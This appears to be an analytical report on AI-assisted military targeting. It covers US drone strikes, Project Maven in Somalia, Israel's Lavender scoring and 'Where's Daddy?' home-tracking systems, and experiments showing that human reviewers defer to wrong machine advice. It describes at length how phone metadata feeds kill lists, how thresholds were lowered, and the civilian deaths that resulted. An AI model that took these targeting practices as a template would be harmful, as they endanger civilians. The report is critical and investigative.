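In November 2012, the military used phone signals and drone video to target Qari Munib, whom it described as a Taliban subcommander. The request for approval required a signals intelligence match, continuous video and a visual identification within 24 hours of the strike, and it listed the military's confidence as between nine and ten out of ten. A phone signal linked to Munib came from a compound where he was known to sleep. A drone's camera found five men there. Analysts matched one of them, in a robe and a white cap,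 to the signal, and the drone killed him.

The military's summary recorded one enemy killed, who had not yet been confirmed as Munib. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition forces had killed Munib in an operation the day before. Either the announcement gave a misleading account of the drone strike, or the man in the white cap was somebody else.

### Somalia before and after Project Maven

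Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used computer vision to detect people and vehicles in drone video. It also aimed to combine this with data from other sensors, but its early role was mainly to analyse images, so it is only indirect evidence about phone metadata. It is relevant because it is a rare case where someone has tried to compare deaths from strikes before and after the military introduced machine learning.

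In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Namir Shabibi of Airwars used the reporting of the journalist Katrina Manson, who found that Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars had been recording alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so it could compare the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the version in The Intercept, gives the counts:

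| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from the rise in the average.

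The change in the share of harmful strikes may be due to chance. One in seven of the 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of the 153 is about 31. If the true risk had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would appear roughly a quarter of the time.

Even if the risk did rise, Maven may not have been the cause. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the danger to civilians. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't compare strikes that used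 Maven with those that didn't.

The rate of civilian deaths also depends on the period chosen. Earlier Airwars totals in Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* cover whole presidencies and include ground operations. Airwars counted at least 134 civilian deaths in 276 actions during Trump's first term, or about one for every two actions. The rate was higher under Bush and Obama, with at least 59 deaths in 67 actions.

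The military's own figures are of little help. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018.

Shabibi acknowledges these difficulties and concludes only that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is fair. A spokesperson for Palantir, the company that supplies the Maven software, said the technology was critical to "the protection of civilians", but the reported response contains no data. According to Manson's book, the first models correctly detected less than 30 percent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 percent, though these figures may not apply to Somalia.

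One attack in Syria gives more direct evidence of what Maven did. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that, during the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

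The software correctly detected a vehicle. Someone then had to decide whether the people in it were a threat, and if Barakat's account is true, that decision was wrong. But without the software, the Americans might never have noticed the vehicle. A program that flags phones could contribute to a death in the same way, by drawing attention to someone whom analysts then misjudge.

### Mistakes that would count as successes

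The Haymaker slides give the clearest measure of how many people died because they were near a target, but they don't show how many were civilians. No comparable figure exists for strikes in which the phone's user was not the intended target. This happened at least once, in Takhar, and the drone operator believed it happened repeatedly. Calculating a rate would require investigating a representative sample of strikes as thoroughly as Clark investigated Takhar. She had unusual advantages, including officers willing to explain their reasoning and an intended target who was still alive to be interviewed.

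If a program mistook an innocent person's habits for a militant's, the error would be even harder to detect. If a drone killed the driver whose number ends in 417 because a classifier had flagged him as a courier, the military would record a jackpot, since he was the intended target. Nobody could later disprove the report by finding the real courier alive in Pakistan, because there would be no real courier. None of the strikes described here is known to have started with a classifier's score.

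## Testimony about Israel's Lavender system

Officers who approved strikes in Gaza have said that many of those strikes started with a classifier's score. Abraham (2024) reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had used targeting software in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The article, *‘Lavender’*, ran in +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call. The officers described Lavender, a program that gave almost everyone in the Gaza Strip a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as possible targets.

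Many of the strikes didn't involve drones. Three of the officers said the army killed junior suspects only with unguided bombs, which bring down a whole house, because guided ones were expensive and in short supply. Crewed jets presumably dropped most of them. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock says Lavender's results go into the attack schedules of fighter jets, bombers, artillery, drones and ground troops. Lavender still belongs with the American programmes in this report because it picked people partly by how they used their phones.

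### The witnesses

All six officers are anonymous, and one journalist, Yuval Abraham, reported their accounts. The Guardian published its own version, but +972 had shared the accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024), so both stories rely on the same witnesses. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, points out that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the military's systems.

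The accounts are still worth taking seriously. The officers described their own part in killing large numbers of civilians, and some defended the software, so they don't seem to have been trying to discredit it.

Abraham and Rachel Szor later directed a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), they write that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years and had published some of the testimony in earlier articles. The film therefore adds witnesses, but the same journalist helped find and question them.

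Human Rights Watch (2024) instead examined officials' public statements, press reports and data that the military had apparently put online by mistake. It could not document when or where the army had used any of the tools, but it confirmed one of the functions the officers described.

Support for the individual claims varies a lot. (Unit 8200 is Israel's signals intelligence unit.)

| Claim | Basis |
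|---|---|
| Unit 8200 has used a program that finds new suspects by their resemblance to known militants | A public talk by one of its officers |
| The army has software that signals when a marked person reaches a particular place | Confirmation by Human Rights Watch, and the officers |
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four officers |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target | Two officers |
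| The training data included civil defence workers | One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender |
| Lavender marked some minors | One source |
| Changing phones or sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant raised a person's score | Inference from a book by Unit 8200's commander |

### What went into the score

Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and that officers built the case against each one by hand. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which summarises the Guardian's version, reports that several people would discuss the target and a legal adviser would sign off. After 7 October the army decided that every member of Hamas's military wing was a target, whatever his rank. The list would grow from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, and Israel had not routinely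 tracked most of these men. B., a senior officer, said, "We didn't know who the junior operatives were."

Lavender's trainers started from people they regarded as known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program learned which characteristics these people shared and scored the rest of the population on them. The NSA's courier search had the same structure, with a handful of labelled cases and a mass of unlabelled ones. Human Rights Watch says the technique relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That is too harsh on the method, which can rank people well if the known members resemble the unknown ones, but it may be a fair description of the examples Lavender learned from.

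The source who worked with the training team said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whose job includes searching bombed buildings for survivors. He pointed out that this would be a problem even for someone who thought such people deserved to die. A program trained on a rescue worker's calls will pick out other people who make similar calls, who might include an ambulance driver or a doctor.

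The characteristics that Lavender used are much less certain. The usual examples are changing phones every few months, changing address often and belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant. They come from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book that explains how to build a "target machine" but doesn't mention Lavender. Unit 8200's then commander, whom Human Rights Watch names as Yossi Sariel, wrote the book.

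Some of the likely inputs are metadata, including contacts between phones, changes of handset, group membership and phone locations. Woodcock's co-author, the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, lists others that are not metadata: satellite images, surveillance video, drone data, payments, family relations and the communications themselves. The book also recommends using photos and battlefield information.

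Outsiders don't know how much weight Lavender gave to each input, but the officers' account of its mistakes is a clue. They said it wrongly marked police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communication patterns were similar to those of militants. It also marked people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. In these last two cases, the program had probably attached a militant's records to the wrong person rather than misclassified anyone's behaviour.

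Limited phone ownership must also have made it harder to score residents from phone data. Before the war, Gaza had about 2.3 million residents and, according to its telecommunications ministry, 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions, so at least 55 percent of residents had no subscription of their own. If Lavender scored almost everyone, many of those scores came from other kinds of data or from somebody else's phone.

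### Moving the cut-off

The army listed people whose scores passed a cut-off, and B. said it moved that cut-off to meet demand for targets. On days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and superiors shouted at the officers to bring more. The figure of 37,000 dates from a time when the cut-off was low. At times the army also defined a Hamas operative so broadly that the program produced "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers", on whom B. thought it a shame to waste bombs.

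Pressure for more targets apparently came from as high as the prime minister. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. When told the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets, he answered, "I don't care about targets." By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. That total includes buildings, which a separate program called The Gospel helped find, so it doesn't measure Lavender's output.

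Ben Daniel argues that the killing could not have reached this scale without AI. The cabinet exchange only partly supports him, since a government willing to bomb without targets doesn't need a program to find them. His argument is more convincing about the army, which needed such a program if every strike had to have a target that an officer could approve.

### What 90 percent accuracy meant

About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They concluded that the program had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army had used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool until then, but after the check it allowed officers to adopt the program's lists automatically.

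The staff sampled people who were already on the list, so the 90 percent figure measures precision. It isn't directly comparable to SKYNET's 0.008 percent, which was a false alarm rate measured on ordinary phones. But Lavender's precision implies a false alarm rate of roughly 0.16 percent. If 10 percent of the 37,000 people it marked were mistakes, it wrongly marked 3,700 of about 2.3 million residents.

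This rate is 20 times worse than that of the NSA's better version and close to the 0.18 percent of its first version. That first version would have had a precision below 1 percent even if there were 1,000 couriers' phones to find. Lavender's precision could be much higher because its targets were far more common. If 33,300 of the people it marked were militants, they made up about one resident in 70, compared with perhaps one phone in 550,000 for the couriers in Pakistan.

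The 0.16 percent is also an average over a population that includes many children. If a quarter of the residents were men of fighting age and all the errors were among them, Lavender would have marked about one in 150 innocent men of that age.

All of this assumes that the figure of 3,700 errors is correct. For a sample of 300, the 95 percent confidence interval around 90 percent runs from 86 to 93 percent, or 2,600 to 5,100 errors on a list of 37,000. Changes in the cut-off could matter more than sampling error, because the staff checked the list at only one cut-off, and a lower one adds people who look less like militants. If the list had 20,000 names when they checked it, and only 60 percent of the 17,000 names added later were correct, there would be 8,800 errors and precision would have fallen to 76 percent.

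It is also unclear what "correct" meant. Abraham describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere he writes that the remaining 10 percent were not members of its military wing. Affiliation is the broader standard, because Hamas governed Gaza and a ministry clerk could be affiliated with it without having held a weapon. If the staff used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted the marking of a civil defence worker as correct.

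The sources also did not explain what evidence the staff looked at. If the staff looked mostly at the phone data that had produced the score, they would have tended to agree with the program whether or not it was right. Checking a sample from the list could not reveal how many militants Lavender had missed.

### Twenty seconds and a man's voice

After the army accepted the sample, officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence on a junior suspect or find out why Lavender had marked him. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspect and reviewed dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked only that the target was a man, apparently by listening to the voice of the person using the phone. The army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

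At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour per name, a team of ten working 40-hour weeks would need almost two years. An officer who defended the procedure said there was no time in a war to build a case against every target, and that he was willing to accept the software's margin of error for junior militants.

According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that had changed hands. A militant gave his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the army bombed that person at home with his family. B. said this happened often but gave no number. If the militant had given the phone to his wife, the officer would have heard a woman's voice and rejected the target, but this check would not have ruled out a son or brother. It also would not have ruled out the invented driver who uses his brother's old handset, if the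 brother had been in Hamas.

These deaths may not be part of the 10 percent, in which case they would come on top of the 3,700. Someone checking the sample could correctly confirm that a named man belonged to Hamas, and the army could still kill his son because the son was carrying the phone.

The army could have roughly estimated how many innocent men Lavender had marked by counting the women its officers rejected. If a program takes no account of sex and marks innocent people more or less at random, it will mark about as many innocent women as innocent men, so each woman an officer removed would suggest one innocent man still on the list. None of the officers mentioned anyone counting the women.

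B. nevertheless trusted the system. He said that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and that he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His worry about grieving soldiers is reasonable, but the army's earlier procedure had required several people and a legal adviser, so it didn't leave the decision to one such soldier either.

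### "Where's Daddy?"

Lavender produced names, and other software alerted officers when to attack. One program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people and notified a targeting officer when one of them came home. Human Rights Watch confirmed this function but couldn't establish any other technical details. An officer called A. said that the army attacked homes by choice and that it was "much easier to bomb a family's home". The army's surveillance could link almost everyone in Gaza to a house.

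In the first two weeks, officers entered several thousand people into the tracking programs: members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source said that "in the end it was everyone" Lavender had marked. Another said he added about 1,200 names one day "totally of my own accord", because the number of attacks had dropped. He later considered this a serious decision, and said such decisions were not made at high levels.

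Human Rights Watch argues that neither cell tower triangulation nor GPS data is accurate enough on its own for a precise strike. That claim may be too broad, since American equipment on drones could place a phone to within 30 feet. In Gaza, however, power cuts and damage to the network made phone tracking less reliable. Even an exact position doesn't show who has the phone. Abraham reported that the army several times bombed a house at night when the target wasn't there, because officers had not checked the target's location in real time.

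Other people were usually present. Two sources said that in the early weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. said the army lowered the limit from 15 to five after the first week, which made attacks very difficult when a whole family was home, and then raised it again. The army allowed more than 100 civilian deaths for a senior commander on several occasions.

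These limits don't show how many people died in each strike. According to UN figures for the first month, 6,120 of the dead, more than half of the total, came from 1,340 families, an average of between four and five deaths per family. This fits a policy of bombing people at home, but it doesn't show which houses the army had chosen because of Lavender, or whether the man it wanted was inside.

### The denial and the talk

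The Israeli military rejects the officers' account. In a statement that The Guardian printed in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called some of the claims baseless and attributed others to a misunderstanding of its directives and of international law.

The military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources to keep information on members of armed groups up to date, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It said information systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions and the military's own additional restrictions.

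On the strikes, the military made these points:

- Members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, as are people directly taking part in hostilities, and its policy on this did not change during the war.
- Officers assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually, and the military does not strike if it expects excessive harm.
- Commanders judge proportionality on what they know before a strike, so its results in hindsight are not the test.
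- It chooses munitions with civilians and nearby infrastructure in mind. Unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, its aircraft calculate where to release them, and the "clear majority" of its munitions were precision-guided.
- Hamas places fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals, mosques and schools and uses civilians as human shields, while Israel attacks only military targets and investigates exceptional incidents.
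- There was no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

In its reply to +972 and Local Call, the military also denied that a kill list existed. UPI (2024) reported that four days after the article appeared, military spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information on alleged Hamas targets. Israel has also compared the system to a glorified Excel sheet, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper that classifies Lavender as a decision-support system.

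The claim about prediction is hard to reconcile with a public talk that the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, identified only as Col. Yoav, gave in February 2023, eight months before the war. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he described a system that can "locate dangerous people" based on a list of people the unit had already incriminated, and called it one of the most significant tools the unit was operating.

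According to The Jerusalem Post, Yoav said the unit starts with an original group, identifies its members' close contacts, calculates features, ranks the results, sets thresholds and uses intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm. Human Rights Watch, which studied the presentation, identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning and quotes its purpose as "finding new terrorists". Yoav said the unit had used the system in the fighting of May 2021 to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. He said new digital methods had helped it produce 200 new targets in ten days, when the same work had sometimes taken almost a year.

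A program that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants is meant to predict who is a militant. Human Rights Watch believes that Yoav was describing either Lavender or another tool based on the same technology. If it was another tool, Lavender could still be only a database. But the military denied using any system that tries to predict who is a militant, and this denial can't be right unless the military had given up one of its most significant tools within about a year. Perhaps it meant only that no program makes the final identification. Yoav had stressed in the talk that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions".

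The military's claims about human review are harder to test, because the military described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if someone counted a 20-second check as an independent examination. The officers said the army had approved such brief checks. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* agrees with the military that Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, but experts interviewed for the article blamed the commanders who decided how to use the system.

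Abraham cites US intelligence estimates, reported by CNN in December 2023, that about 45 percent of the munitions Israel's air force had used in Gaza were unguided.

The talk also gives reason to doubt the 90 percent figure. Yoav said the unit had updated its systems 150 times during the ten days of fighting in 2021. If Lavender changed at a similar rate, the sample soon reflected an outdated version. If officers' approvals served as feedback, 20-second approvals would have trained the program to treat its mistakes as correct.

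### Stored calls and newer tools

Later reporting has shown that Israeli intelligence had far more than metadata. *Data is control*, the Guardian's review of a year of investigations, describes a surveillance programme that collected nearly all Palestinian phone calls and stored them on Microsoft's cloud. After an inquiry, Microsoft cut off Israel's access to some of its technology, which is good evidence that the reporting was at least partly right.

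Analysts could use stored calls to check a suspect in ways that phone records don't allow. An analyst who listens for an hour may learn, for example, that the suspect repairs water pumps. Some reviewers of targets in Gaza evidently had audio, since they judged whether a voice was male, but B. said they listened for nothing else.

The military has also built a language model similar to ChatGPT for analysing surveillance data. At first, "we had no clue how to train a foundation model," a former intelligence official named Sayedoff said in a presentation quoted by The Guardian. Officials asked OpenAI, without success, to run ChatGPT on the military's secure systems. After 7 October, reservists with experience of such models returned to the unit. The tool could help an analyst check a suspect properly or assemble a weak case faster. The military declined to answer questions about the model.

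Other reports are about finding people Israel already wanted to kill. Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* describes the search for the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari in October 2023. Intelligence staff couldn't find him until Unit 8200 intercepted his communications and used AI audio tools to locate him. The strike on 31 October killed him and about 50 other militants, according to Ynetnews, and human rights organisations reported more than 125 civilian deaths.

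Officers in the documentary *NAZA* describe software that drew on thousands of hacked phones. They say the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, could be enough to trigger an airstrike, according to the Reuters report *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026). The military did not immediately respond. A child's greeting is better evidence that the father has arrived than the position of his phone, but it doesn't show whether he is a militant.

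In Iran, the targets were even better known, and no classifier was needed to propose the supreme leader as one. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) draws on interviews with anonymous security officials, who described a new classified AI platform that searches hacked data for clues to leaders' movements. Israel had penetrated street cameras, payment systems and the hubs that carry Iran's internet traffic. Iran restricted the use of phones by leaders' guards, but the officials said this was only a temporary setback, because guards check their phones as soon as a shift ends. By the Israeli military's count, Israel had killed more than 250 senior Iranian officials since the war began on 28 February. The security officials had good reason to advertise their success.

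The case of Ahmad Turmus in Lebanon is closer to target generation. Bulos reports in *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* that Turmus, a 62-year-old liaison between Hezbollah and the residents of a border village, turned off his smartphone and left it at home when he went to a meeting in February 2026. Soon after he returned and switched it on, an Israeli officer called and asked whether he wanted to die alone or with the people around him. He chose to die alone and drove away, and two missiles hit his car. Israel acknowledged the attack and said he had been working on "military and financial matters" for Hezbollah. His family said he was a former fighter now in an administrative role.

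Bulos writes that an algorithm picked Turmus, but the evidence is weak. It comes from an unnamed AI specialist, formerly with defence firms, who explained how such systems combine phone metadata, SIM swaps, location and social media, and who described what "probably" happened without claiming to know the case. Such a system could have scored Turmus highly, since one of his sons had died as a Hezbollah fighter. Vasji Badalic, a criminologist interviewed for the article, warns that software can mistake fighters' relatives for fighters because they communicate in similar ways. But Israel may have identified Turmus without an algorithm. He held a known position in a small village, Israel had long had access to Lebanese databases of phone subscribers, and he told his family he hadn't bothered to change his phone because the Israelis already knew him.

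## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

The Israeli military says that its analysts examine every target independently, and the NSA's slides include a "human in the loop". In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The main worry is automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines this as over-reliance on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Researchers can test how well people check a machine by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong.

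### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which the machine's advice was worthless. In each of 12 rounds, a student saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. Four had a symbol for enemies and four had a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which symbol it had. A robot also classified the picture, and the student answered again, then either fired a missile or withdrew.

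The robot contradicted the student in half of the rounds, regardless of who was right. It had warned the students beforehand that it could make mistakes. The researchers showed the students pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike to make them take the task seriously. Holbrook and colleagues then repeated the experiment online with a larger and more varied group.

| | 135 students | 423 online volunteers |
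|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers still correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Choices to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

After the robot disagreed with them, the online volunteers did worse than if they had tossed a coin, because their first answers were usually right and they often switched to the robot's wrong one. Across all rounds, the drop in accuracy was only about half as large, because participants almost always kept their answers when the robot agreed. The robot's appearance made little difference. When it was a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box, people still reversed 65 percent of the answers it disputed.

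The participants had some reason to defer to the robot. On average, they rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100, and the online volunteers thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Nobody told them after a round who had been right. They saw the robot disagree with them six times in 12, but this was weak evidence that it was unreliable, because even a robot with 90 percent accuracy would have disagreed at least that often with about one student in six. An analyst who never learns whether the people he approved as targets were really militants is in much the same position.

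More encouragingly, participants were less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire, and a program that proposes targets mostly gives advice to kill.

Advice can also lead people to choose someone they would never have considered. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. Nobody who worked unaided chose person C. Among those told that an AI had chosen C, 35 percent chose C too, making it the most common answer. Everyone who picked C said they did so because they trusted the AI, and one wrote that "artificial intelligence makes no mistakes".

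### Does experience help?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received a second opinion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the opinion was right and whether its source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

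People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to overconfidence, since people who know a little about AI may have learned what it can do but not where it fails. These percentages include changes for the better, so they measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them. Skill at the task also mattered. People who misidentified every practice aircraft changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who identified them all correctly.

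Three years later, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which a careful person could work out the right answer from the picture. When given AI advice in these rounds, cadets followed it in switching to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, and civilians 9.0 percent.

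Those rates are low partly because the AI was right about half the time. When it was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets had about an 8 percent chance of following it and civilians about 18 percent, after adjusting for practice scores, sex, knowledge of AI and other factors. Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't establish that, because people who get into West Point differ from other students in many ways. The cadets were also volunteers, and they took the test after chatbots had become common.

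Cadets were far easier to influence on a moral question. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets spent three months working on simulated military operations with either a robot or a human assistant. Each cadet then chose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. When the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. When the assistant then advised them to protect civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed again.

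The robot and the human were about equally persuasive, at 49 and 48 percent, but with groups this small the real difference could be as large as 25 percentage points. The experiment also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The result is still relevant to targeting, because a reviewer has to judge how many bystanders a strike may kill as well as whether the target is a militant.

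None of these experiments used intelligence analysts or phone records, and no one could die if a participant made a mistake. Holbrook and colleagues say their task was not meant to model real targeting. Real consequences might make people more careful, but phone records may be harder to check than pictures. The cadets could compare an aircraft's wings with a guide, but an analyst can't tell just by looking at a phone's records whether its owner is a courier. In the simulated drone mission, people who felt less certain of their answers were more likely to defer to the robot.

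### When people ignore good advice

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification. Too much trust has also been deadly. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to an error in an automated aid and to a habit of relying on its automatic settings.

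In a program that searches phone records, algorithm aversion would usually cause reviewers to miss a real courier. But as the Vincennes case shows, it can also lead to civilian deaths if someone overrules software that correctly indicates a target is harmless.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets ignored good advice in 44 percent of rounds and civilians in 45 percent, much more often than they followed bad advice. These figures look far too high. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and about 44 percent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 rounds with advice. The researchers analysed 516, so they apparently included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The AI's advice would have been correct in about half of these, or 258, and the researchers count 229 of those as rejections. But the cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly,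 so in many of the 229 rounds they must already have had the right answer and kept it.

Research on criminal justice offers better evidence that people can resist a machine's recommendations. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction. They changed their own predictions in only a minority of cases. The researchers had told them that the computer was right 68 percent of the time, so their reluctance may have been sensible caution. In another experiment, people were more inclined to follow an algorithm when it rated Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. A reviewer who already suspects people from a certain district could likewise be more inclined to follow a program when it flags them than when it clears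 them.

### Attempts to make reviewers more careful

Officials who use risk scores often see the machine's answer first and then press a button to confirm or change it. In Catalonia, prison officials use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite research showing that officials agree with it 96.8 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of the inmates it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Such a high agreement rate suggests that the human check seldom changes the rating. It doesn't prove that officials approve most of the system's mistakes, because it covers all ratings, including those of inmates correctly rated as low risk.

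One remedy is to have reviewers give their own judgment before they see the machine's advice. Agudo and colleagues gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements and an AI's assessment of the defendant's guilt. In the third case, the AI contradicted the evidence. Participants judged that case less accurately when they saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. This is partly unavoidable, since advice can't influence an answer that someone has already given. The remedy's practical value depends on whether people keep their answers after seeing the advice.

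Earlier experiments that Agudo and colleagues review suggest that judging a case before seeing the machine's answer helps. In one, people estimated whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. They were most accurate when they made an estimate, saw the algorithm's, and then revised their own. In another, people identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal, and those who answered first were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, though many still did. But every participant in the simulated drone mission also answered first, and most of them still deferred to the robot. Judging first seems to work best when people have good evidence of their own.

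It is also hard to apply to target generation. Analysts look at the driver's records only because the program flagged him, so they know its result before opening the file. An agency could avoid this by hiding the scores and mixing flagged phones with unflagged ones. Analysts would then have to judge each file on its contents, and the agency could count how many unflagged phones they approved. None of the experiments described here tested this.

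A longer review is useful if the analyst spends it getting new evidence, but time alone may not help. One Israeli officer said he spent twenty seconds on each Lavender target, which is clearly too short to investigate anyone. In the simulated drone mission, though, people could look at the final picture for as long as they wanted, and they still deferred to the robot because the picture no longer contained the information they needed. Horowitz and Kahn found slightly more switching in their harder rounds, but they had changed both the time limit and the visibility of the aircraft, so their results don't show the effect of time by itself.

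**Information about reliability.** Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in training. The comparable civilians barely reacted to the difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets pay attention to the right things. But in the experiment, the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was correct. Telling reviewers how reliable a program is will help only if the information is true, and a figure such as Lavender's 90 percent could make them less careful if it came from an easier test or a stricter cut-off. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

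**Explanations.** *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that explaining a program's advice can make people more willing to accept it when it is wrong. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. If a program's explanation lists weekly trips and frequent SIM changes as the reasons for flagging 417, an analyst can quickly confirm both, but still won't know why the man travels, which is harder to find out.

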